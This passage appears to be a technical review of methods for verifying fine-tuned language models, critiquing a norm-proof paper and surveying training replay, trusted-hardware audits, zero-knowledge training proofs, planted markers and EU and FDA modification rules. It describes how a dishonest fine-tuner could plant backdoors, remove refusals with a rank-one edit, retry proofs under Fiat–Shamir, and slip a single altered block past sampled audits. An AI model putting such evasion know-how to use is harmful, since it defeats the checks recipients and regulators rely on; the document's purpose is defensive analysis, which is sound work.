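The 99.6% rejection rate does not fit the norm proof's published settings. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's own values: m = 40 projections and an allowed error of δ = 0.005. If the policy limits the norm to ε, the threshold for each projection is

```
ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ)) = ε × √(2 ln 16,000) ≈ 4.4ε
```

When an update is spread over many weights, its projections approximately follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the update's norm. For an update of norm 1.5ε, the threshold is therefore 4.4/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations from zero:

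```
chance that one projection exceeds it    ≈ 0.34%
chance that at least one of 40 does      = 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^40 ≈ 13%
```

In 500 trials, the proof should have rejected about 63 such updates, not 498. The table shows the same calculation for other norms. The last column uses the same 40 projections but adds up their squares, with a threshold that wrongly rejects 0.5% of updates exactly at the limit.

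| Norm of the update | Rejected by the published test | Rejected by a test on the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0ε (allowed) | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 1.35ε | 4% | 62% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 88% |
| 2.0ε | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.5ε | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 2.9ε | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

According to the paper's soundness theorem, the test with these settings will reject at least 99.5% of updates with norm above 1.35ε. But by this calculation, it reaches that rejection rate only when the norm is almost 2.9ε.

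The trials may have used different settings from those in the paper. A lower threshold alone would not explain the result well, because rejecting 99.6% of updates at 1.5ε would require a threshold of about 2.3ε. The test would then also reject around 60% of honest updates exactly at the limit.

The formula for the number of projections, m, also doesn't match the trials. It sets m to 4 ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up, which gives 3 for the trials' ε of 3.0, but the trials used 40. The number of projections a test needs shouldn't depend on the units, but expressing the same weights and limit in units a thousand times smaller would raise ε to 3,000 and lower m to 1.

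### The error in the soundness argument

The soundness argument uses a standard inequality in the wrong direction. The inequality limits how often a projection can be large:

```
chance that |projection| > t   ≤   2 exp(−t² / (2 × norm²))
```

The inequality helps protect honest fine-tuners, because it shows that a small update will rarely exceed the threshold. Soundness requires a guarantee that a large update will exceed the threshold often enough. Both the proof sketch and the appendix treat the inequality as if it gave this guarantee, and replace the right-hand side with a lower bound of 1 − 2 exp(−t² / (2 × norm²)).

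For an update of norm 1.35ε, this would mean that each projection exceeds the threshold at least 99% of the time, but the normal approximation gives about 0.1%. The mistaken minimum also falls as the norm rises, so larger updates would have a weaker guarantee of rejection.

The normal approximation makes the test look more reliable than it is when an update is concentrated in a few weights. If only one weight changes, every projection equals plus or minus that change, so the update can have a norm of up to 4.4ε and pass every time.

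The weakness matters more if the recipient sets a generous limit. The April version suggests setting ε at two to three times the norm of honest updates. With a limit of three times that norm, an update spread over many weights would have to be almost nine times as large as an honest one for the test to reject it 99.5% of the time.

Even so, the published test would catch a wholesale replacement. Suppose the policy limits the change in each matrix to 13% of its norm, the largest change Altaf measured between a base model and its instruction-trained version. An unrelated matrix differs by about 141%, almost 11 times that limit, and the chance that all 40 projections stay within the threshold is around one in 10²⁰.

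### Why a 0.5% error is too large

An error rate of 0.5% might be acceptable if the fine-tuner had only one chance. In an interactive test, the recipient chooses the sign patterns after seeing the commitment, and a failed attempt exposes the fine-tuner. But the recipient would have to take part in every proof, and other people would have no reason to trust a record of the exchange, because the two parties could have agreed on the sign patterns beforehand.

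Most practical systems therefore use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which calculates the random choices by hashing the commitments. Anyone can then check the finished proof, but the fine-tuner can also run the test privately. If an attempt fails, the fine-tuner can commit to the same weights with new random numbers, which produces new sign patterns, and show the recipient only the attempt that passes.

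If an oversized update passes 0.5% of the time, a fine-tuner needs an average of 200 attempts, and each attempt requires only the projections, not a full proof. For an update with a norm of 4ε, the average rises to about 300,000 attempts, which is still feasible for a computer. If the chance of an oversized update passing were 2⁻¹²⁸, a trillion attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁸⁸ chance of producing a success.

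*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning about its own norm test. It proves an error rate for the interactive version of the test and advises setting that rate low enough to allow for the Fiat–Shamir transform. Its example is 2⁻⁵⁰, at which cheating would take about 10¹⁵ attempts.

### Norm proofs that work

The flaw is specific to this test, and better norm proofs exist. Many come from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. The server must reject oversized updates without seeing them. An auditor's problem is mathematically close to this.

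*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses random projections but adds up their squares. It draws the multipliers from a normal distribution instead of using random signs, so the sum divided by the update's squared norm follows a chi-square distribution, whether the update is concentrated or spread out. Participants commit to their updates before the system generates the multipliers.

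This test typically needs several thousand projections to make an honest update almost certain to pass. An update slightly over the limit can still pass, but becomes less likely to do so as its norm rises. With 3,000 projections, the chi-square distribution implies that the test could accept updates at the limit and reject those above about 1.4ε, with an error probability of roughly 2⁻¹²⁸ in each case.

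*Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) also uses random projections. Its soundness argument includes a step missing from Shang and colleagues' argument, a lower-tail bound that limits how often a large update can produce a small result. However, the noise the protocol adds to protect the data makes the estimate less precise. According to Rothblum and colleagues, the protocol might accept an update 50 times over the limit even when the parties tolerate a 1% error.

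A proof can also check the norm exactly. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime q, so they first scale the weights and round them. The difficulty is that a large total can wrap around and look small. With q = 101, changes of 10 and 1 would appear to have norm zero:

```
10² + 1² = 101, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 101
```

*Armadillo* (2025), another federated-learning system, prevents this by combining two proofs. One shows that the squares add up to the required total modulo q, and the other shows that every number is too small for the total to wrap around. To prove that a norm is below a limit, rather than exactly equal to it, the prover can add four extra numbers whose squares make up the difference. Four are always enough because every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The basic proof is not zero-knowledge, so the system also masks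 the numbers in it.

PINE handles wrap-around with further random projections. For an update of ten million numbers, the proof adds only 0.13% to the data a participant sends. But PINE splits each update between two servers and relies on them not to share what they receive, so it doesn't suit a single recipient who has only a commitment.

Shang and colleagues could also have used a general-purpose proof system, which can prove the result of almost any calculation. In their revised version, they compare their method with one such system, Groth16, whose norm proof is only 192 bytes. But the work of generating such a proof grows with the number of weights.

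### Do short proofs require a structured update?

Shang and colleagues also claim that short proofs require limits on the update, such as limits on its norm, rank or sparsity. They argue that if a policy allows updates with no structure, the proof's length must grow in proportion to the number of weights, n.

This lower bound applies only to statistical soundness, which requires a proof to withstand a cheating fine-tuner with unlimited computing power. Such a fine-tuner could also break any short commitment. A model with a hundred million 16-bit weights contains 1.6 billion bits, so an enormous number of different models must share the same 256-bit commitment. Finding two that do is infeasible in practice but possible with unlimited computing power. The rank, norm and sparsity proofs rely on such commitments, so they don't have statistical soundness either. With ordinary, computational soundness,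 a general-purpose proof can be short even for an unstructured update, as the April version acknowledges.

The argument for the lower bound also has a gap. It relies on a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a list of n bits. Alice sends Bob one message, and he has to decide whether their lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t places, where t is a fixed fraction of n. According to the paper, the message's length must be proportional to n.

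A much shorter message is enough if Alice and Bob can use shared random numbers. Suppose the lists differ in either at most 10% or at least 30% of places. Alice sends her bits from 100 randomly chosen places, and Bob counts how many differ from his. He should find about 10 or fewer in the first case and about 30 or more in the second. With a cut-off of 20, he will be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the lists contain a thousand bits or a trillion. *One-sided error communication complexity of Gap Hamming Distance* (Klenin and Kozachinskiy, 2016) gives the known general limit on the message length, which is constant when the two distances are t and 3t.

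The source cited for the lower bound concerns a much harder problem. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008) proves that the message must grow in proportion to n when Bob has to tell a distance of at most n/2 − √n from one of at least n/2 + √n. For lists of a million bits, that means distinguishing 499,000 differences from 501,000. The paper also notes that a constant-factor gap requires only a constant amount of communication. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance* (2010) reports that a wide gap can still require long messages if the parties use no randomness, but Shang and colleagues allow their proof system to make errors.

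A more basic problem with the April version is that its lower bound assumes the recipient can see both W0 and W*. Such a recipient could count the changed weights directly and would need no proof.

The claim that structure is necessary therefore remains unproved. Structure may still reduce the computation needed to generate a proof, which is the main obstacle for large models.

### What a valid proof would establish

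With a sound norm test and real polynomial commitments, the system could prove that the committed W* differs from the committed W0 by an update of the agreed form. If every block had a suitable norm limit, the proof would rule out a large replacement presented as a small update. It would not show which model a hosted service runs or how W* behaves. For example, a rank-one edit that removes refusals would comply with a rank-8 policy.

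Shang and colleagues mention one mathematical link between the size of an update and its effect, called a Lipschitz bound:

```
change in output ≤ L × norm of the update
```

The constant L has to cover the worst possible combination of input and weight change. In a deep network it can be very large, because each layer can magnify a change made in an earlier one. If ten layers each multiply a number by 2, an input of 1 produces an output of 1,024. Raising the first multiplier from 2 to 2.01 raises the output to 1,029.12, so a change of 0.01 in one weight changes the output by 512 times as much. With 32 such layers, the factor would be about two billion.

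Real layers usually magnify some patterns and shrink others, so few changes grow this much. A simple Lipschitz bound doesn't account for this, because it multiplies together the largest possible magnification of every layer. It can allow a change of millions in a token's score, when a change of two or three would be enough to turn a refusal into an agreement. The bound would be correct but too loose to be useful to the recipient.

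A more precise value of L would help only partly, because the bound limits the size of any change in the outputs, whether harmful or useful. A norm limit strict enough to guarantee that the model still refuses every dangerous request could also prevent the fine-tuner from doing the job the recipient ordered.

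## Can the fine-tuning process itself be checked?

A cryptographic limit like the one Shang and colleagues propose restricts how far the weights can move, but not how the fine-tuner changes them. A recipient can instead ask for evidence that the agreed training produced the delivered weights. Once both sides fix the starting weights, data, settings and random choices, training has only one correct result, apart from rounding. A fine-tuner who edits the weights by hand or adds a hidden term to the training objective will usually get a different result.

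Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. The fine-tuner shouldn't make these choices alone, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who controls the random numbers can use them to hide a backdoor in at least one simple kind of network.

### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to run the agreed training again and compare the weights. A recipient who does this pays for the training twice and no longer needs the fine-tuner's copy. Repeating the full training makes more sense for an auditor, because one run can reassure everyone who downloads the model.

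Two honest runs can also disagree. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  100 + 0.4  →  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  100 + 0.8  →  101
```

Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly, and the differences carry over from one training step to the next. An auditor must either prevent these differences or decide how large they can be.

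Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, prevent them by using the same type of GPU, the same software and a fixed order of calculation on both sides. They repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. The fixed order and some record-keeping made training a 7-billion-weight model 13–50% slower, depending on text length.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) allow for differences in hardware. They run the agreed training honestly on several types of GPU, measure how much the gradients differ, and use the results to limit how much deviation they accept. They compare gradients because later operations, such as capping the size of an update, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. When they reused a limit with other datasets, layers and GPUs, it wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% at worst. None of the attacks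 they tried succeeded, including one that kept its changes within the limit while trying to alter chosen answers. Checking randomly selected parts of the run added 14.3% to the total computation.

This method covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that many training programs keep. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had a 0.1% chance of rejecting honest work, an audit with 300 independent checks would reject about 26% of honest runs.

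### AFTUNE's grid of blocks

Both methods require the fine-tuner to show the auditor the weights and training data, which the owner of a proprietary model may refuse to do. AFTUNE, published by Jin and colleagues in March 2026, keeps the weights hidden from the customer by running the checks in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest to outsiders which code it ran. The provider can't alter the checking program, and the customer sees only whether the check passed.

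The test environment had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a large model, so AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs, keeps a record and checks parts of that record afterwards. It divides training into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. One block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive steps.

What enters a block determines everything that happens inside it. The inputs are the block's weights and optimiser state at its first step, the activations from the layers before it and the gradients from the layers after it. During training, the provider saves these boundary states, along with the block's results, and sends their hashes to the customer as commitments. To check a block later, the trusted environment:

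1. loads the saved states and confirms that they match the committed hashes;
2. repeats the block's calculations, including its weight updates;
3. compares the results with the recorded ones, allowing for rounding.

The provider calculates the hashes, so a matching hash alone proves little. But each block's results are the next block's inputs, and the chain starts from the base model and the training data. The provider can't choose either for a particular customer, because it must publish the base model's hash before agreeing to any contract, and the customer supplies the training data and can hash it independently.

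Larger blocks make recording cheaper but take longer to check. These figures are for training on 2,048 examples:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
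| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

These runs used a simple optimiser that stores little extra data. With AdamW, a common optimiser that stores two extra numbers per weight, the overhead for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks rose from 21% to 33%.

Checking every block is slow. Llama's 32 layers and the run's 128 steps divide into 128 blocks of 4 × 8. At 48 seconds each, checking them all would take about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training run itself. Several environments can check blocks in parallel, but most customers would check only a sample.

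The rounding allowance seems to leave attackers little room. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or alter a chosen answer, and the smallest they found were still orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. The same method can check individual answers from a hosted model, which would reveal whether the provider had substituted another model.

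### What a random sample catches

Suppose a training run has 10,000 blocks and the recipient checks 300 at random. If the fine-tuner tampered with 1% of the blocks, then

```
chance of catching it ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%
```

If the fine-tuner tampered with only one block, the chance is 300/10,000, or 3%.

| Altered blocks out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
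|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling works well against a fine-tuner who cheats to save money, because large savings require skipping a lot of work. Jin and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3.1 8B, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a fine-tuner who skips a quarter of the training steps.

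A backdoor may need only one altered block. The fine-tuner can train honestly, make a rank-one edit to a single matrix during one step, and then continue training honestly from the altered weights. Every later block would pass the check, because its results follow correctly from its inputs. If the fine-tuner changes a tenth of the model's weights in a single step, checking half of the 4 × 8 blocks gives only a 50% chance of catching the change. With narrower blocks, the same change touches two blocks instead of one, and the chance rises to 75%.

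An edit that removes refusals across the whole model is easier to catch. If the edit changes all the layers at one step and the grid divides the layers into eight groups, it alters eight blocks. Checking 3% of the blocks would find the edit about 22% of the time.

To rule out a one-step change, a recipient must check nearly every block or know where to look. Poisoned examples have to enter through the model's first layers, so a recipient looking for them can concentrate on the input blocks there. If 10% of the training data is poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks at random has a 36% chance of finding the poison. Checking half as many blocks, all of them input blocks, raises the chance to 98%.

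A weight edit has no such fixed entry point. Xia and colleagues tried to find suspicious steps from the fine-tuner's own reports of the loss and the size of each update. They calculated how many of 100 steps an auditor would have to select for at least a 90% chance of including one that had been altered:

| Tampering in five of the 100 steps | Random selection | Selection guided by the reports | Change in audit time |
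|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Weight update skipped | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The reports flagged two of the five steps with the wrong learning rate, but none of the skipped updates. The reports are also easy to falsify. In a simulation where the fine-tuner reported ordinary-looking values for the altered steps, guided selection did worse than random selection.

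Sampling also works as a deterrent, provided the fine-tuner commits to the whole record before learning which parts the recipient will check. With a 3% chance of being caught, a cheater loses on average once the penalty exceeds about 32 times the gain. That might deter a company that wants to save computing time, but it might not deter a fine-tuner who wants to sabotage one particular customer.

### Proving every step

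A zero-knowledge proof of every step would close this gap and keep the weights and data secret. *VeriLoRA*, which Liao, Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, introduces such a system for LoRA training. The system proves that the fine-tuner correctly calculated the model's output, the gradients and the new adapter weights at each step.

Matrix multiplications become polynomial equations that the recipient checks at random points, much as in the rank proof. Other operations, such as the one that turns token scores into probabilities, don't fit this form easily. For these, the fine-tuner proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table of correct values.

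Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one training example per step. Generating a proof took between 122 and 249 seconds per step, and checking it took less than four. The smallest model needs only 0.89 seconds for an ordinary step, so generating the proof takes about 137 times as long, although the paper describes the slowdown as roughly a thousandfold. One pass over 10,000 examples with that model would take:

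```
ordinary training       10,000 × 0.89 s  ≈  2.5 hours
generating the proofs   10,000 × 122 s   ≈  14 days
checking the proofs     10,000 × 1.87 s  ≈  5.2 hours
```

On these figures, checking the proofs takes twice as long as the training. A recipient who is allowed to see the weights and data would do better to repeat the training, so these proofs are useful mainly when the weights or data must stay secret.

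*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the recipient's work by merging the proofs for all the steps into one, which is about 4 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Before training, the fine-tuner publishes commitments to the starting weights, the dataset and the settings. Each step's proof shows that its examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the committed settings. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share of medical examples, without revealing which examples the fine-tuner used.

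Generating the proof for one step took 16.8 seconds with a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds with a rank-16 adapter. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so these times can't be compared with VeriLoRA's. Proving 10,000 steps at 16.8 seconds each would take almost two days. The proof system works with whole numbers, so training has to use approximations, which made the fine-tuned models 2–3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

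The two systems concentrate on LoRA because it leaves few weights to update. Akgül and colleagues say that full fine-tuning remains expensive to prove.

### Planted markers

A customer with no access to the training record can still test whether the fine-tuner trained on the customer's data. In *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024), the customer adds a small number of backdoor examples with a known trigger to the training set, then checks whether the returned model has learned them.

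The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong response by chance if the provider had not trained on the data. Suppose the customer plants five markers, and a model not trained on them would give each expected response 1% of the time. If the responses are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If all five appear, the customer can be almost certain that the provider trained on at least some of the data.

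The test is meant to catch a provider that charges for fine-tuning but returns the same base model to everyone. Jin and colleagues argue that it catches only providers that skip the training entirely. A provider could still pass after training on the markers and only half of the other examples, or after completing the agreed training and then editing the weights. Su and colleagues make the same objection to planted markers in general, since a provider can preserve them while skipping work or making targeted changes.

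### Who supplied the data?

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the committed data and settings produced the model. What this rules out depends on who chose the data:

| Tampering, if every step is verified | Recipient supplied and checked the data | Fine-tuner supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights outside training | Excluded | Excluded |
| Adding a hidden term to the agreed objective | Excluded | Excluded |
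| Training on poisoned examples | Excluded, if the recipient's check was good enough | Not excluded |
| Weakening refusals with harmless examples | Not excluded | Not excluded |

When the recipient supplies the data, the fine-tuner can't add or replace examples, because the hashes would no longer match. But the model can still lose its safety behaviour by accident, as Llama 2 Chat did after training on ordinary instructions. A proof of that training would have been valid. A recipient who collected the data from the web may also have picked up an outsider's poisoned examples.

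A fine-tuner who supplies the data can include poisoned examples, commit to the whole set and train on it as agreed. The proof then passes because the fine-tuner followed the agreement. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that the fine-tuner has committed to as out of scope. Akgül and colleagues enforce rules on things such as sources, licences and quotas, but a poisoned example with an approved source and licence could satisfy them. Inspecting the data may not help either, because a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough and some look harmless.

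A commitment to the data is still useful if someone discovers a backdoor later. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee who adds poisoned examples before training and deletes them afterwards. If the provider had committed to the full dataset and proved that it trained the model on that dataset, nobody could later pass off the cleaned version as the original. Investigators could demand the committed data and search it for the trigger.

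### Signed files and provenance records

Signing a model file takes little effort. The fine-tuner signs the file's hash, and anyone with the fine-tuner's public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file. If a hosting site or an intruder replaces the model before it reaches the recipient, this check will fail. The signature also makes it hard for the fine-tuner to deny having released the model. But a valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because the fine-tuner can sign a backdoored model too.

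A provenance record lists where a model came from, including its base model, data, code and settings. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes. But the fine-tuner can still write a false entry, and Xia and colleagues point out that sealing a record doesn't make its contents true. Akgül and colleagues similarly distinguish provenance records, which state the intended settings, from proofs of what the training program did.

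A trusted execution environment can add some evidence by attesting that an approved training program ran with the stated settings. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this increased running time by 3–6%. They warn that such attestation can't settle disputes about which data the fine-tuner used.

Provenance records also make the stronger checks possible, because an auditor can't repeat a training run without the exact starting weights, data order and random seed. For OLMo 2 1B, whose true parent was hard to find, a signed record containing the parent's hash would have identified the right file.

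## How do laws and contracts decide whether a change is small?

Regulators also need a way to decide when a modified model requires new checks. The European Union has one test for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own approach to medical devices. None of these rules uses the norm, rank or sparsity of the update Δ.

### A third of the original training compute

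The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, specify when this happens.

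Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the training compute (number of arithmetic operations) used for the modification, with a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model.

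For many language models, compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Take a model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a fine-tuner who makes three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

```
original training   6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion  = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
threshold           one third of that            = 2.4 × 10²³
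fine-tuning         6 × 8 billion × 15 million   = 7.2 × 10¹⁷
```

This job uses a millionth of the original compute. To reach the threshold, the fine-tuner would have to train on five trillion tokens.

A fine-tuner who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In the example, the fixed threshold would be about seven times lower than the one based on the original model's actual compute, but reaching it would still take almost 700 billion tokens.

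A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

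The recipient of a fine-tuned model may also be its provider. Under the guidelines, a company that releases a model it had a contractor develop is the provider. A company that hired a dishonest fine-tuner for a very large retraining could therefore be legally responsible for documenting changes it didn't know about.

### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission wanted conditions that developers could easily check. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and the guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30%. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said companies should find it fairly easy to apply a related compute test that helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

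Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original training compute also avoids penalising people who modify large models. Training on the same data takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many weights, so people modifying large models would reach a fixed threshold with much less data.

The threshold is high partly to spare smaller firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below it, so the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission says few modifications reach the threshold now, but it expects more to do so as developers use more compute to modify models.

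These are reasonable grounds for deciding who has to write documentation, but they don't make compute a measure of harm. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. It expects modifications above the threshold to change a model significantly, but smaller ones can too. Training on ten examples was enough to undo one commercial model's refusals.

Because the one-third threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle treat a much smaller modification as significant. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment in which a change above one third is generally presumed significant. According to the FAQ, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the one-third threshold is the test. A fine-tuner who removed refusals with very little compute would therefore probably not become a provider.

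### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a regulated product. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a substantial modification. A change has to meet three conditions:

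- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

The definition sets no minimum size. An edit to a few weights could qualify, while retraining the whole model might not.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. According to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The recital exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the original provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

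CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, shows how hard the definition can be to apply. In its example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

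- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different demographic groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

In each case, whether a change counts as small depends partly on what the first conformity assessment covered. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment allows more changes without a new one.

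An edit that removes refusals could affect compliance, but the definition doesn't mention refusals. CERRE suggests that official guidance list changes to safeguards, such as replacing guardrails or altering safety thresholds, among those that may affect compliance. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

The definition also leaves out tampering before the system goes on the market. If a fine-tuner plants a backdoor in a model and the recipient then builds a recruitment system on that model, the backdoor is already part of the system the recipient has to assess, and the recipient's tests may well miss it.

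These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption.

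### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices in the United States can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

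Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what the plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. An invented plan for software that finds strokes in brain scans might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modification | Retrain every three months on new scans from the same types of scanner |
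| Method and tests | On a fixed set of scans, the new version must find at least 95% of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could reduce accuracy for rare types of stroke, so the manufacturer reports those results separately |

A retrained version that found only 93% of strokes would fail the plan's test. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan, however accurate it was.

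Of the three approaches, this one is closest to what a recipient needs, because the plan specifies both what may change and how well the result must perform. But its value depends on its tests. A model with a backdoor can meet an accuracy target, since it may be as accurate on clean inputs as a model without a backdoor.

A change that passes its own tests can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The risk system's vendor retrains it under an agreed change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system may then perform worse, because the same risk score now means something slightly different than it did when the alarm system was tested.

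### A cheap edit and a long retraining

Two changes to the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier example show how the tests differ. In the first, a fine-tuner removes most of the model's refusals by making a rank-one edit to each of many matrices. Most of the compute goes to running the model on prompts to find the right direction for the edit. At about two operations per weight per token, 50,000 tokens require 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly a billionth of the original training compute.

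In the second case, an honest fine-tuner trains the model on another six trillion tokens of medical text and checks that it still refuses harmful requests. This takes 40% of the original compute. At least one descendant of Llama 2 was trained further on nearly this scale.

| Test | What it measures | Edit that removes refusals | Long, harmless retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Compute spent on the modification | Misses it | Catches it |
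| EU substantial modification, for high-risk systems | Unplanned effects on compliance, or a new intended purpose | Catches it if losing refusals affects compliance | Allows it if the first assessment covered it, or if compliance and purpose stay the same |
| FDA change control plan, for medical devices | Whether the change matches the plan and passes the agreed tests | Outside the plan, unless the plan describes such an edit | Allows it if the plan describes it and the model passes |

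As a safety test, the compute threshold gets both cases wrong. The other two tests can get both right, but only if someone knows about the edit. A secret edit to a high-risk system could legally be a substantial modification from the day the fine-tuner makes it, but nobody will start a new conformity assessment until the fine-tuner discloses the edit or someone else discovers it.

A dishonest fine-tuner could also hide the edit in retraining that an FDA plan allows. The manufacturer would then run the agreed tests on the edited model, but these would expose the edit only if they included enough requests that the model should refuse.

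### What a contract can require

The AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a model for it, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would cover a recipient who builds a recruitment system around a fine-tuned model, but only from the postponed dates.

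Suppliers who release their tools or components as free, open-source software are exempt from this rule, unless what they release is a general-purpose AI model. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a LoRA adapter published without its base model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers.

Article 25 sets more detailed duties for cases where someone substantially modifies a high-risk system and becomes its new provider. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. These duties are subject to trade secret protection and don't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. They mainly help the modifier understand the original system,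 but a recipient who distrusts the modifier needs the same kind of information about the modification.

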